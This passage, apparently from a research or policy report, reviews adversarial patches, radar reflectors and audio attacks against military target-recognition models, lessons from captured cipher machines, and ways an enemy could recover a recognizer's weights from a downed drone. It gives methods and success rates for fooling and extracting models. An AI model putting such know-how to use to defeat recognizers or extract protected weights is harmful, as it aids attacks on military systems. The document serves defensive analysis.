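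Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size to separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering part of the roof. The pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector, including the one the attacker had full access to. Among the segmentation models, one the attacker had never seen lost 59.6 points in the main run, while the one they designed the decal for lost 12.7. The test used only three vehicles, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an attacker can do better against a fragile model they have never seen than against a sturdy one they know completely.

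### RAND's field trial with printed patches

RAND's second experiment gave the attacker full knowledge and tested whether a physical patch would work. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues describe it more fully in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They placed patches on a Jeep Wrangler and on the ground beside its route, then drove it around a property in the Mojave Desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone. Most of the 22 videos were shot from an altitude of 400 feet.

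The targets were versions of Faster R-CNN trained on overhead images from satellites, aircraft and a low-flying drone. The researchers optimized each patch under random changes of rotation, size, position and brightness so that it would not depend on a single view. When they pasted the patches into digital images, detection fell to nearly zero.

The printed patches were far less effective. At about 100 feet, they could still stop a model from locating the Jeep correctly, and in one example the model marked it as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which is a stronger conclusion than the RAND report's.

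They also acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that they did not explore the possible settings systematically. None of their models was state of the art or adapted to the site, and the one trained on satellite images often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The trial shows that a patch can work perfectly in a digital test and fail outdoors, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

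The 100-foot limit also depends on the equipment. A patch of width *s* at distance *d* appears about *fs*/*d* pixels wide, where *f* is the lens's focal length in pixels. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, *f* was 711, so a two-meter decal was about 47 pixels wide from 30 meters and 24 from 60 meters. A lens with ten times the focal length would show the same detail from ten times as far away.

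Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic surveillance distances an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields. That would be true with the same camera, but a reconnaissance aircraft normally carries a much longer lens, which makes both the patch and the vehicle larger in the image. Their advice to the defender is more convincing. They suggest using a recognizer that can identify a vehicle from very few pixels, because a patch on the roof then has even fewer pixels to show a pattern. They also suggest running the recognizer on each image at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size may fail at another.

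### The claim about one detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch would not protect a moving vehicle for long. If the patch works on 99 percent of video frames, the recognizer still detects the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. They consider that enough to track the vehicle.

The calculation assumes that frames are independent, as a note in the RAND report states. But the angle, distance and light barely change between successive frames, so if the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this mistake in their statistics by treating repeated views of one parked vehicle as related observations.

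As a rough correction, suppose the view changes enough to count as a new draw only once every *T* seconds. The chance of hiding for a full minute is then 0.99 raised to the power 60/*T*.

| Time between independent views | Average wait for a detection | Chance of hiding for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 second (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | About 1 in 70 million |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 55 percent |
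| 10 seconds | About 17 minutes | 94 percent |

The recognizer would still detect the vehicle in 1 percent of frames over a long period, but the detections would come in bursts with long gaps between them. An isolated detection may also be of little use, since a system that raised an alarm whenever it detected a vehicle in just one frame would probably produce many false alarms.

RAND's conclusion may still be right for another reason. An attack that works 99 percent of the time from one position probably won't work that often from every position. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, decals worked on 28.9 percent of the vehicles seen from within 10 degrees of directly overhead, and on none seen from more than 60 degrees away from overhead. A drone that circles its target can reach an angle from which the patch doesn't work, and the enemy can't control the drone's path.

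### Radar and sound

Enemies can deliver some attacks more easily than a printed patch, such as placing a corner reflector to disrupt synthetic aperture radar. This radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. A corner reflector, three metal surfaces at right angles, sends the radar signal straight back and appears as a bright spot in the image. Reflectors are cheap and portable, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that one a foot wide could obscure nearby objects.

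Researchers added simulated reflectors to radar images of ten types of military vehicles. With a reflector at the center of each vehicle, the detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. To place the reflectors, an enemy would need to know only the position of their own vehicles, and nothing about the model. But when the researchers retrained the detector on images that contained reflectors, its score rose to 56.

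Retraining helps only after the defender has noticed or anticipated the tactic. Zhang and colleagues expect bright spots to attract attention, and think the defender might send a camera to take a closer look. They don't rule out that larger reflectors could hide a scene completely.

In a more recent simulation, *SAIPAS* (2025) used a model to help place the reflectors. Four reflectors fooled radar classifiers 69.1 percent of the time on average, and eight fooled them 82.2 percent. The attack sometimes worked without access to the target. Placements calculated on one small network fooled another 76.9 percent of the time, more often than the white-box attack did, but placements calculated on other surrogates did worse than white-box ones.

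Attackers who know a radar classifier's full design can still fail to fool it. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), three standard white-box attacks, which use this knowledge to change the radar images directly, succeeded on average 70 to 73 percent of the time against eight classifiers.

RAND tested sophisticated and crude attacks on a program that identified speakers from voice recordings. The program was right 82 percent of the time without an attack. An attack calculated from a neural network's gradients reduced its accuracy to 70 percent, while adding static reduced it to 56 percent and lowering the sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the gradient attack was designed for a transcription program, not for one that identifies speakers. Even so, someone who wants to avoid identification may do better with a method that requires no knowledge of the listener's software.

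Delivery was again a problem when Zhang and colleagues sent the altered recordings over a radio. Noise kept the software from transcribing the speech, whether or not the recordings had been altered. They also cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack that needs only queries and worked 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. Tests of this kind usually take place in a quiet room, with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

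### Whether newer physical attacks work better

Learning a model's design and controlling what it sees are separate problems for an attacker. RAND's least informed attacker did great damage to the small classifier because they could alter every pixel, while the attackers in the desert knew everything about their targets and achieved little. Espionage can solve the first problem, but an enemy who steals the model still can't choose the drone's altitude, angle or lens.

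Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this lack of control reduces an attacker's success. With full knowledge of the segmentation model, they designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated overhead images, and all 24 attacks succeeded. A single decal that had to work for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded on 41.7 percent of the same images. In near-overhead views, the single decal's success rate fell from 69.1 percent at heights of 19 to 30 meters to 3.6 percent at 50 to 63 meters.

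They then printed decals, put them on die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances scaled to match. None of the attacks succeeded, but the trial was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate that the simulation predicted.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report better results for the attacker. They had full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector, and in digital tests their roof patch cut its mAP from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20, so simply covering the roof accounted for much of the drop.

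Printed roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters also worked on real cars. From a height of about 40 meters, they reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. From a drone at about 60 meters, the three results were 21, 51 and 75 percent. Lower confidence doesn't always hide a car. If a detector is normally 95 percent confident and reports anything above 50 percent, cutting its confidence to 75 percent of normal leaves it about 71 percent confident, so it still reports the car.

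These results exceed the 100-foot limit from the Jeep trial, but they may not show recent progress. Woo and Lee cite a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues for their table of physical results, so the measurements may date from about the same time as RAND's. In that case, the difference probably comes from the patches, cameras and detectors. Woo and Lee also found that strips placed around the car were most effective in digital tests, but roof patches generally worked better outdoors, so an enemy who relied on digital tests could have chosen the wrong design.

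The clearest reports of success come from tests at shorter distances or on small model cars. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches stayed effective in real driving scenes, where the camera is close to the road. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that every physical test succeeded, but the tests used a few photographs of 18-centimeter model cars in front of projected backgrounds. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used model cars, at 1:24 scale.

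Some clothing is now designed to hide people from drones. *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterns meant to keep working as a drone changes its height and angle, and reports much lower detection rates for several detectors. A program office can test such patterns on its own recognizer without knowing what an enemy has stolen. It can print them and film them with the camera it expects to use, from the heights it expects to fly.

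## What captured cipher machines and codebooks taught

Armed forces have been losing codebooks and cipher machines to enemies for more than a century, and historians can now read some of the secret reports that assessed the damage. Target recognizers are too new to have a comparable record of how long a secret design lasts in wartime.

### The Magdeburg codebook

On August 26, 1914, the German cruiser Magdeburg ran aground off the coast of Estonia. The crew destroyed the forward section, but two Russian cruisers arrived before they could finish, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1914* (2024). The Russians recovered the Signalbuch der Kaiserlichen Marine (SKM), a German naval codebook, and passed a copy to Britain. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, received that copy in October, according to its National Archives catalog entry, *Signal code book*.

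A codebook is a dictionary that replaces words and phrases with groups of letters. All German warships needed the same one, so a single wreck exposed messages from the whole fleet. The navy also disguised the letter groups with a cipher and changed its key from time to time, but codebreakers who had the book could work out each new key. Britain obtained three German naval codebooks early in the war, and the last reached London only in December 1914, according to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The Naval Historical Society of Australia's claim that the British were decoding all German naval wireless traffic by November is therefore probably too strong. In January 1915, decoded messages allowed the British fleet to intercept a German squadron at the Dogger Bank.

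The German commander in the Baltic soon warned that the Russians had probably found the codebook, but the navy kept using it until 1917. To replace it, the navy had to print a new one and get it to every ship and shore station.

*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973) describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) later limited the damage from lost codebooks. The agency replaced most codes every 24 hours and gave forces in different regions different codes, so a book lost in the Pacific would not expose messages in Europe. This required about five million printed copies a year. Even so, Boak considered codes by far the weakest systems the agency used.

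### Naval Enigma

Germany's Enigma machine enciphered each letter by sending an electric current through a plugboard and a row of wired wheels, called rotors, which turned as the operator typed. The German navy relied on three kinds of secret. The first was the wiring of the rotors, which was fixed and the same in every machine. The second was the machine's settings, which the navy changed daily. The third was the short signal books, which reduced a routine report, such as the weather or a convoy sighting, to a few letters before encipherment. The navy could replace these books but seldom did.

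An Enigma operator chose three rotors out of eight and put them in order (336 ways), turned them to a starting position (26³, or 17,576 ways) and connected ten pairs of letters on the plugboard (about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ ways). That gives about 9 × 10²⁰ settings, far too many to try one by one. The plugboard accounted for most of that number, but codebreakers who correctly guessed the text of part of a message could test the rotors without trying every plugboard arrangement. This left 336 × 17,576, or about 5.9 million, possibilities, and the British built electrical machines called bombes to search them.

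British codebreakers read little naval Enigma in the first 21 months of the war. On May 9, 1941, British sailors boarded the submarine U-110 and took its Enigma machine, instructions and short signal book. The codebreakers already knew the rotor wiring, so the papers were more useful than the machine. Key lists seized from German trawlers that spring and summer soon expired, but the codebreakers had used them to read messages and learned from those which phrases to guess in later ones.

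In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a fourth rotor, and the British lost access to their messages for more than ten months. They regained it through papers that three sailors took from the sinking U-559 on October 30. Two of the sailors drowned. The papers included the current short weather book, which helped the codebreakers guess the text of weather reports. For those reports, operators set the fourth rotor so that the machine worked like the older three-rotor model. The existing bombes could therefore find most of the day's settings, and the codebreakers then had to try only the fourth rotor's 26 positions to read ordinary messages. The navy still changed its keys every day, but the weather book stayed in use for months and helped the British find each new key.

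German officials investigated the security of their ciphers several times. *Der Fall WICHER*, an article by Meyer released by NSA, recounts that in 1939 they found decrypted messages showing that a Polish organization had been reading Enigma. The officials could not learn how from documents or interrogations, and they dropped the matter after changing some procedures. A naval review in October 1941 found no problems, according to a bibliography's summary of Mulligan (1985), *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*. In 1943 a spy in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading U-boat messages, which set off a new crisis.

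The investigators had little direct evidence that the enemy was reading their messages, because reading an intercepted message leaves no trace. The British kept U-110's crew from seeing the boarding, and often sent a search plane before an attack so that the Germans would think the plane had found the target. A captured key list was also a poor explanation for a leak that lasted years, since the keys would have expired. But the investigators' main mistake was to underestimate what an enemy would be willing to build. Mucklow (2015), in *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*, quotes the German cryptologist Erich Huettenhain, who told his captors that Enigma was unbreakable if operators followed the instructions. He said a vast installation of data-processing machines might break it, but thought this only slightly possible.

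### SIGABA

The American army and navy used a stronger rotor machine, SIGABA, for their most important messages. One of its designers, William Friedman, had broken an earlier American machine without being told how its rotors were wired, by exploiting the regular pattern in which they advanced. SIGABA therefore used a second set of rotors to move the main ones irregularly. Mucklow traces the design to Kerckhoffs's principle. The settings for a month fitted on one sheet, and the services kept spare rotors ready in case an enemy captured a set.

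The American services still guarded SIGABA's design closely. They did not share it with the British, even though the two countries had to exchange secret messages, and instead adapted some American machines to work with a weaker British one. After the war, armed personnel guarded every SIGABA around the clock. The services worried less that an enemy would read American messages than that it would copy the design and make its own messages unreadable. Kerckhoffs's principle does not address this danger. The danger also applies to AI, since a country that captures a good recognizer can use it as well as try to fool it.

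In February 1945, someone in Colmar, France, about four miles from German troops, stole an army truck containing a SIGABA cipher machine. *The Colmar Incident*, an article released by NSA, describes what followed. The army noticed the theft the next morning and suspended the affected cipher systems that day. General Eisenhower ordered a search, and units across the theater checked the serial numbers of their trucks. Searchers found the truck on March 9 and the last of its safes, at the bottom of a river, on March 20. Two Frenchmen said a farmer had taken the truck to move his furniture. Nobody appeared to have opened the safes.

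SIGABA supports the view that a design can stay secret. The Allies questioned captured codebreakers for months after the war and found none who knew how it worked. But the army and navy had only about 10,000 machines between them and normally kept them under guard, and the army spent six weeks searching for one that went missing. No armed force could do the same for thousands of expendable drones that fly over enemy territory.

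### The Pueblo and the Walker spy ring

North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, in January 1968. The crew had too much to destroy and poor tools for doing it. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites an NSA estimate that up to 80 percent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment on board were compromised. The crew had destroyed only 5 percent of the electronic gear beyond repair or use.

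Losing the cipher machines seemed to do the least damage. NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) lists four types of machine among the losses, along with seven maintenance manuals and the keys for January to March 1968. It rates the threat to future messages from the loss of the machines as "zero", because NSA had designed them to withstand an enemy who understood them completely. Users stopped using the captured keys on January 24, and NSA had replaced all the reserve keys by March 1.

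NSA officials wrongly presumed that the crew had destroyed the keys for November and December 1967, as regulations required. They learned otherwise when North Korea released the crew after eleven months. By then, much of the traffic from those months was no longer in American files, so nobody could work out what an enemy might have read. NSA thought the Soviet Union could read the messages if it had recorded them and obtained the keys.

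The report also warned that detailed knowledge of American practice would make it much easier to exploit keys obtained by spies. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had already been selling keys to the Soviet Union for about 19 months when NSA wrote its assessment in July 1969. He began in December 1967, according to Crypto Museum. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) notes that his ring continued until the mid-1980s.

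With a machine and the right keys, the Soviets could read any American message they had recorded on those circuits. Crypto Museum thinks it logical to assume that North Korea passed its captured machine to them, while Unredacted says only that the Soviets possibly had access, so it is unclear how much the capture added to what Walker sold. NSA's reasoning about the machines was sound, but it depended on the keys being secret, and the agency did not know that they no longer were.

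### The EP-3 on Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew had about half an hour before landing and nearly as long on the ground to destroy the sensitive material on board. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made public the US Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, which describes the results.

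| Material | What the crew did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 95 percent of the keys and codebooks | Threw them out of the plane | No known loss |
| The remaining communications keys | Tore them up by hand | Officials replaced them within 15 hours |
| The worldwide key for GPS | Left it on board | Officials replaced it in 11 days, for 250,000 users |
| 16 cipher devices | Erased the keys but left the devices intact | Little damage |
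| Two computers with software for analyzing signals | Failed to destroy the data | China probably copied everything |
| Manuals and databases on radars | Left most of them behind | China could learn what the US knew and did not know |

Losing the cipher material did little harm because NSA assumed, from the day it issued a device, that an enemy would eventually obtain it. Other parties had already compromised every type of cipher device left on the plane, and parts of one type had appeared on internet auction sites. At worst, China could read two days of low-level messages from a quiet weekend.

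The designers of the signals-intelligence equipment had assumed that crews would always protect or destroy it. One laptop held software with its source code, tutorials and sample signals, most of which the mission did not need. The assessment team believed that Chinese technicians copied the drives and then shattered them. In a laboratory, the team repeated the crew's attempts to destroy the other computer, and its drive survived undamaged.

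The team rated the harm to tactical signals intelligence as "medium", meaning that the US could recover with a concerted effort, and the overall harm to American signals intelligence against China as low. By July 2001 the team had seen no change in Chinese communications. The historian Jeffrey Richelson told The Intercept that the loss may not have been a seismic event for intelligence. The damage assessment says the crew had time to jettison everything sensitive and mainly blames poor training. A separate Navy report found no fault with the crew but recommended regular destruction drills, according to CBS News.

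### How a model differs from a cipher

In these cases, owners misjudged what they had lost even when they knew about the capture. Replacing keys limited the damage from the Pueblo and the EP-3 because the ciphers were strong. It did much less for the SKM and Enigma, whose weaknesses helped codebreakers recover each new key. Because these cases are famous, they can't show how often enemies capture equipment or how often the loss matters.

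An AI model is closer to the second pair, because it has no short key that its owner can replace to restore security. The devices on the EP-3 used 128-bit keys. A new key is one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities and is unrelated to the old one, so the old key doesn't help an enemy find it. A new model's weights are related to the old model's if developers train both on similar images, so a patch made to fool the old model may also fool the new one. Replacing a model may still help, particularly if the new one is of a different kind, but its owner has to measure how much.

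A stolen key, however, is more immediately useful than a stolen model. Someone with the machine, the key and a recorded message can read the message, while someone with a recognizer's weights still has to design a pattern, make it and get it in front of the camera at a suitable distance and angle. RAND's researchers mostly failed at that last step in the Mojave Desert.

The enemy could use the stolen model more simply by photographing their own vehicles from the air and running the pictures through it. This would show which nets, backgrounds and parking places already cause the model to miss them, without any adversarial pattern. The EP-3 carried something similar, a database used to identify individual Chinese ships by the precise timing of their radar pulses. The assessment team thought China could use it to alter the radars and temporarily prevent the US from recognizing the ships. A manual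 on the plane also listed foreign radar modes that American analysts poorly understood, which could help China tailor its deception to those gaps. For a recognizer, the equivalent would be a contractor's test report listing the conditions in which it fails, which could be more useful to an enemy than the weights and much easier to carry away.

The Pueblo case also suggests that a program office should assess its losses together. An enemy might recover a model from a crashed drone and learn from a spy how the onboard software crops each image, or how high the drones usually fly. If the office assessed each loss separately, it could rate each as minor, as NSA did with the loss of the machines while Walker was selling the keys.

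The German navy at least knew how many submarines it was losing. The office might not notice that enemies were using what they had learned, because the log looks the same whether the recognizer missed a launcher or there was none to find.

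## What an enemy can read from a recovered drone or missile

A drone that finds its own targets without a radio link has to carry its recognizer on board, including the weights. If it comes down without exploding or burning, the enemy may get everything that researchers assume a white-box attacker has. The enemy learns much less from a crashed drone that sent its video to a recognizer on the ground. But jamming can cut the video link, which is one reason Russia and Ukraine both now use drones with the recognizer on board.

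### From wreckage to a working copy

An enemy can learn from a drone's surviving parts even without reading any data from them. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a new version of the Shahed attack drone that Ukraine shot down in June 2025. It had an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for AI and video. An infrared camera registers heat, so a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not show up on it. An enemy who has the lens and sensor can also calculate how many pixels a pattern would cover from a given distance.

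A self-destruct charge can keep these parts from the enemy, but it has to work after a crash that may have broken its trigger or power supply. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks, has a programmable self-destruct mode (Shumlianskyi, 2026, *American Hornet*). Russia has still collected the remains of many Hornets.

A drone's storage usually keeps its data without power, so an engineer can copy any unencrypted files from an intact memory chip. Encrypted files are useless without the key, but a drone has no pilot on board to type in a password. Its designers therefore often store the key in a part of the processor that can use the key without revealing it. A captured drone that still works will then decrypt its own files whenever someone switches it on. Secure boot is meant to stop an enemy from loading their own software to copy the decrypted files.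 The processor checks each program's digital signature and starts only software signed by the manufacturer.

That check relies on a short program built permanently into the chip. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in this program on Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch game console and an earlier generation of Jetson modules. The flaw let anyone holding the device bypass the check, and Nvidia could not repair the chips it had already sold. The Orin is a newer design, but a flaw of this kind in a fielded weapon would expose every unit with the same chip.

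Designers can also avoid storing a permanent key by having the crew load a new one before each launch into memory that loses its contents without power. A crash that disconnects the battery then erases the key. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the contents of ordinary memory chips fade over seconds or minutes after the power is cut, and more slowly when the chips are cold. That was a serious problem for laptops stolen while running, but searchers seldom reach a crashed drone so quickly. A drone that lands softly with its battery connected might keep its key for much longer.

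Anti-tamper protection includes these measures and physical ones, such as a mesh of fine wires that triggers erasure if someone drills through it. Such barriers can fail in simple ways. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed that an attacker could tap card data inside certified payment terminals with improvised tools such as a bent paper clip, because the designers had left a data line outside the protected area. An enemy with dozens of wrecks can ruin some while looking for a similar mistake and still have others to study.

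Once the enemy can read the files, they have the software and the weights. They may still have to work out how the software stores the weights, because engineers often convert a network into a form suited to one particular chip. But they can run the converted network on an identical module without understanding its format.

The last step is to run the copy in simulation, feeding it artificial camera images and sensor readings and recording what it does, as drone developers do when they test their own products. The enemy can try a new net or paint scheme thousands of times without risking a truck or alerting the drone's owner. If they have the weights, they can also calculate gradients. If they only have a locked module that runs, they can still try inputs and watch the results, as in a query attack. Protections on the drone don't help once its software runs on someone else's computer. The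 owner can only hope that the simulated images differ from what the real camera records, or that a newer model has replaced the captured one.

### Recovering weights from a locked chip

If the storage is encrypted and secure boot holds, the enemy can run the model on the chip but can't copy the weights off it directly. Researchers have tried to recover weights anyway with side-channel attacks, which measure a chip's power use or radio emissions as these change slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker gives the chip known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how the emissions would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the measurements. A network layer adds up its weighted inputs one after another, so an attacker who has found one weight can go on to the next.

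Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights from two small Jetson modules in this way. Measuring took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the newer Orin Nano, and lining up the recordings took another day or two. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports about 15 million recordings for the Nano. Computing each weight then took five or six minutes. At five minutes each, a network with five million weights would take one machine about 48 years, or 1,000 machines about 17 days. Horvath and colleagues concluded that a well-resourced attacker could recover the weights of a moderately sized model.

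Their attack assumed that the module still worked and that the attacker knew the network's architecture and had an identical module to practice on. A state could easily buy the practice module. When the researchers notified Nvidia, the company advised users to prevent physical access, which an armed force can't do with a drone it sends to crash into the enemy.

Three of the same researchers have since become more doubtful. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, mostly in the first layers, and did not account for errors building up from layer to layer. They simulated an attacker with perfect measurements and counted how many measurements the attacker would need to build a copy about as accurate as the original.

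| Target | Layers | Measurements needed, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an older image classifier | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, a common image classifier | 21 | More than 200,000 |

A small amount of noise could multiply these numbers by 100. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements. Recovering the exact weights was harder, even without noise, and remains unsolved under realistic conditions.

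Exact weights are hard to recover from emissions, partly because of rounding. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, the numbers between 8 and 16 are spaced 1/128 apart. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two different weights can produce identical emissions. A network also discards detail as it works, so the data in deeper layers vary less from one image to the next and the attacker has less to compare. Progress on exact recovery is therefore slow. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack on a single 32-bit weight, the first weight in the first layer.

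But an enemy who wants to hide a truck doesn't need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues note that an approximate copy takes far fewer measurements to obtain and can serve as a surrogate model for making adversarial examples. In RAND's experiment, a good surrogate was almost as useful to the attacker as an exact copy.

The figures also suggest that the encryption key is an easier target than the weights. An AES key can be as short as 16 bytes, and an enemy who recovers it can decrypt the whole model. Chip designers have had decades to learn how to protect keys against such measurements, so a real chip should protect its key far better than the simulated one did. Protection for neural networks is newer, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) deals with adding it to Edge TPUs, Google's small AI chips.

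### American policy already assumes capture

The US Department of Defense expects enemies to obtain some of its weapons. Its Instruction 5200.39 (2015) requires programs to identify critical program information, meaning the elements of a system, such as software algorithms, that give American forces a technical advantage and whose loss would undermine it. Directive 5200.47E (2015) covers anti-tamper protection, which it defines as engineering to prevent or delay the exploitation of that information. One stated purpose is to slow an enemy's development of countermeasures. A recognizer's weights fit the definition of critical program information well, and an adversarial patch is one countermeasure an enemy could develop from them.

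The department's policy is therefore closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than the public dispute suggests. It assumes that hardware will be lost and tries to delay an enemy from learning how it works. The length of that delay is classified, if it is known at all. A program office that tests only against uninformed attackers is relying on the delay being long enough.

Program offices have not always applied the policy consistently. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that program managers had trouble deciding which technologies were critical. Different people could disagree, and no organization could see the decisions across all programs. As a result, one program could leave a technology unprotected while another paid to protect the same technology.

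Deciding whether to pay for protection is harder when the drone is cheap. Shumlianskyi quotes an estimate that a Hornet costs less than €5,000, which leaves little room for expensive protection. But every unit of the same type may carry the same model, so an enemy who recovers one could use what it learns against all the others.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about nine miles from the front. It was a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone. Operators had sent it toward the gas station, and its software was supposed to pick the exact target on the final approach, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians*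 (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both draw on an investigation by The New York Times.

Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Jetson Orin modules but no radio antennas. The data on the module were not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that showed which kinds of objects it had learned to recognize and attack. They didn't need to get past secure boot or measure any emissions.

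The code was better evidence than the hardware. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because a simple autopilot can fly to preset coordinates without an antenna. DroneXL argues that a drone with only a simple autopilot would have no use for a Jetson, but only the code could show what the computer was doing. There is less outside confirmation for the code, since Nvidia recognized its module from photographs, but the description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts.

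The Insider mentions images and code but not weights. A recognizer can't work without weights, so they were probably on the module too, unless the explosion damaged that part of the storage. Whether anyone copied and ran them is not public.

Ukraine used what it found to show that the drone had been searching for targets on its own. The list of target types may have been of more practical use in protecting those targets. The acting mayor counted 54 Russian drone strikes on the city's gas stations in a little over three weeks that July. An owner who knows that the drones look for propane tanks can screen the tanks or change their outline without computing a gradient or knowing anything about the network.

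It is unclear why Russia left the module unencrypted. Russia had begun test flights of AI-guided Molniyas only in May, and the commander of the city's air defenses said the Russians were still looking for mistakes in the system to fix. They may have expected to replace the software before Ukraine could exploit it, or they may not have bothered to encrypt the module.

### The Hornet

Russia has had longer to study the Hornet, which Ukraine has used since the spring of 2025. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had taken the hardware apart but lacked the software that makes it work. By then, according to Shumlianskyi's summary of their findings, Russian analysts had learned from wrecks and from watching attacks about the drone's radio frequencies, its two cameras, and the distance at which it locks onto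 a target, 300 to 500 meters on average. They had also noticed that it sometimes missed because the automatic dive failed to account for small obstacles.

In July, a Russian company that makes drone detectors told the state news agency TASS that the Hornet's computer used a smartphone-type chip and ran software called PRISMA, according to Life.ru's *Smartphone Chips Found in American Hornet Drones* (2026). The company called the software the main threat.

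On December 6, Dmitry Kuzyakin, general designer of the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone developer, said his team had hacked the computer of the Ukrainian Hornet drone. *Russian Engineers Hacked the Brain of the Ukrainian Drone "Hornet"* (Mironov, 2026) reports that he told TASS the engineers had used "neural-network" hacking algorithms and a flight-simulation system. He said they put the computer into what he called a cybernetic sleep, in which it flew simulated combat missions and found and destroyed targets, and repeated this until they fully understood how it worked. He also said they had gained access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian military used.

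Six weeks earlier, in Lenta.ru's *Myth of "Smart AI" in the Ukrainian Hornet Drone Dispelled* (2026), Kuzyakin had said that the same drone used preset navigation and recognition algorithms instead of "smart AI". The Hornet has data on its starting point, its direction and how far it has to fly, but not on its coordinates. It flies to a road, turns to follow it along a route stored in its map, and switches on a recognition system that looks for the types of objects in its database.

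The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance, since most engineers would call software that searches a road for listed types of vehicles a target recognizer. The October description could come from early work on the software, or from wrecks and watching Hornets fly, with some guesswork about the database. Shumlianskyi writes that the satellite receiver has no extra shielding and may be only a backup, which fits other reports of a drone that navigates without coordinates. But he relied on Russian analyses, so this isn't independent confirmation.

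The December claim would be a much bigger achievement, and Kuzyakin offered no public evidence for it. He has an interest in impressing customers and worrying Ukraine. He gave no detection rates, didn't name the software version, and didn't say that his team had extracted the weights. But if the drone did find targets in simulation, its model must have been running with its weights in place, and the engineers could have tested what it missed.

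If he is right, Russia got into the Hornet's software after at most about 20 months of heavy use. That estimate is weak because it comes from one witness with a stake in the matter, but little else is public about how long a recognizer's design stays secret in wartime. The captured version may also be out of date. Shumlianskyi reports, citing Russian sources, that the developers treat the Hornet as a test platform and keep changing it in response to Russian countermeasures.

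### A second Russian drone, an American submarine and an old missile

Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its findings on the V2U, another Russian attack drone, in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that the drone can search for and select targets on its own. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a Jetson Orin, a good camera, a downward-pointing laser rangefinder, and a 128-gigabyte drive. The agency suggested that the drone navigated by comparing the camera's view with images on the drive.

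Teardowns can also mislead, because they cover only recovered units. The V2U in that account had a mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card, and an operator could steer it by video. CSIS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need. Russia changed the design over time, so both descriptions may be correct.

Some of the most exploitable information was visible on the drone's exterior. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, reported that V2Us in a group used colors on their wings to recognize one another and stay in formation. An enemy could try to use those colors to confuse the group.

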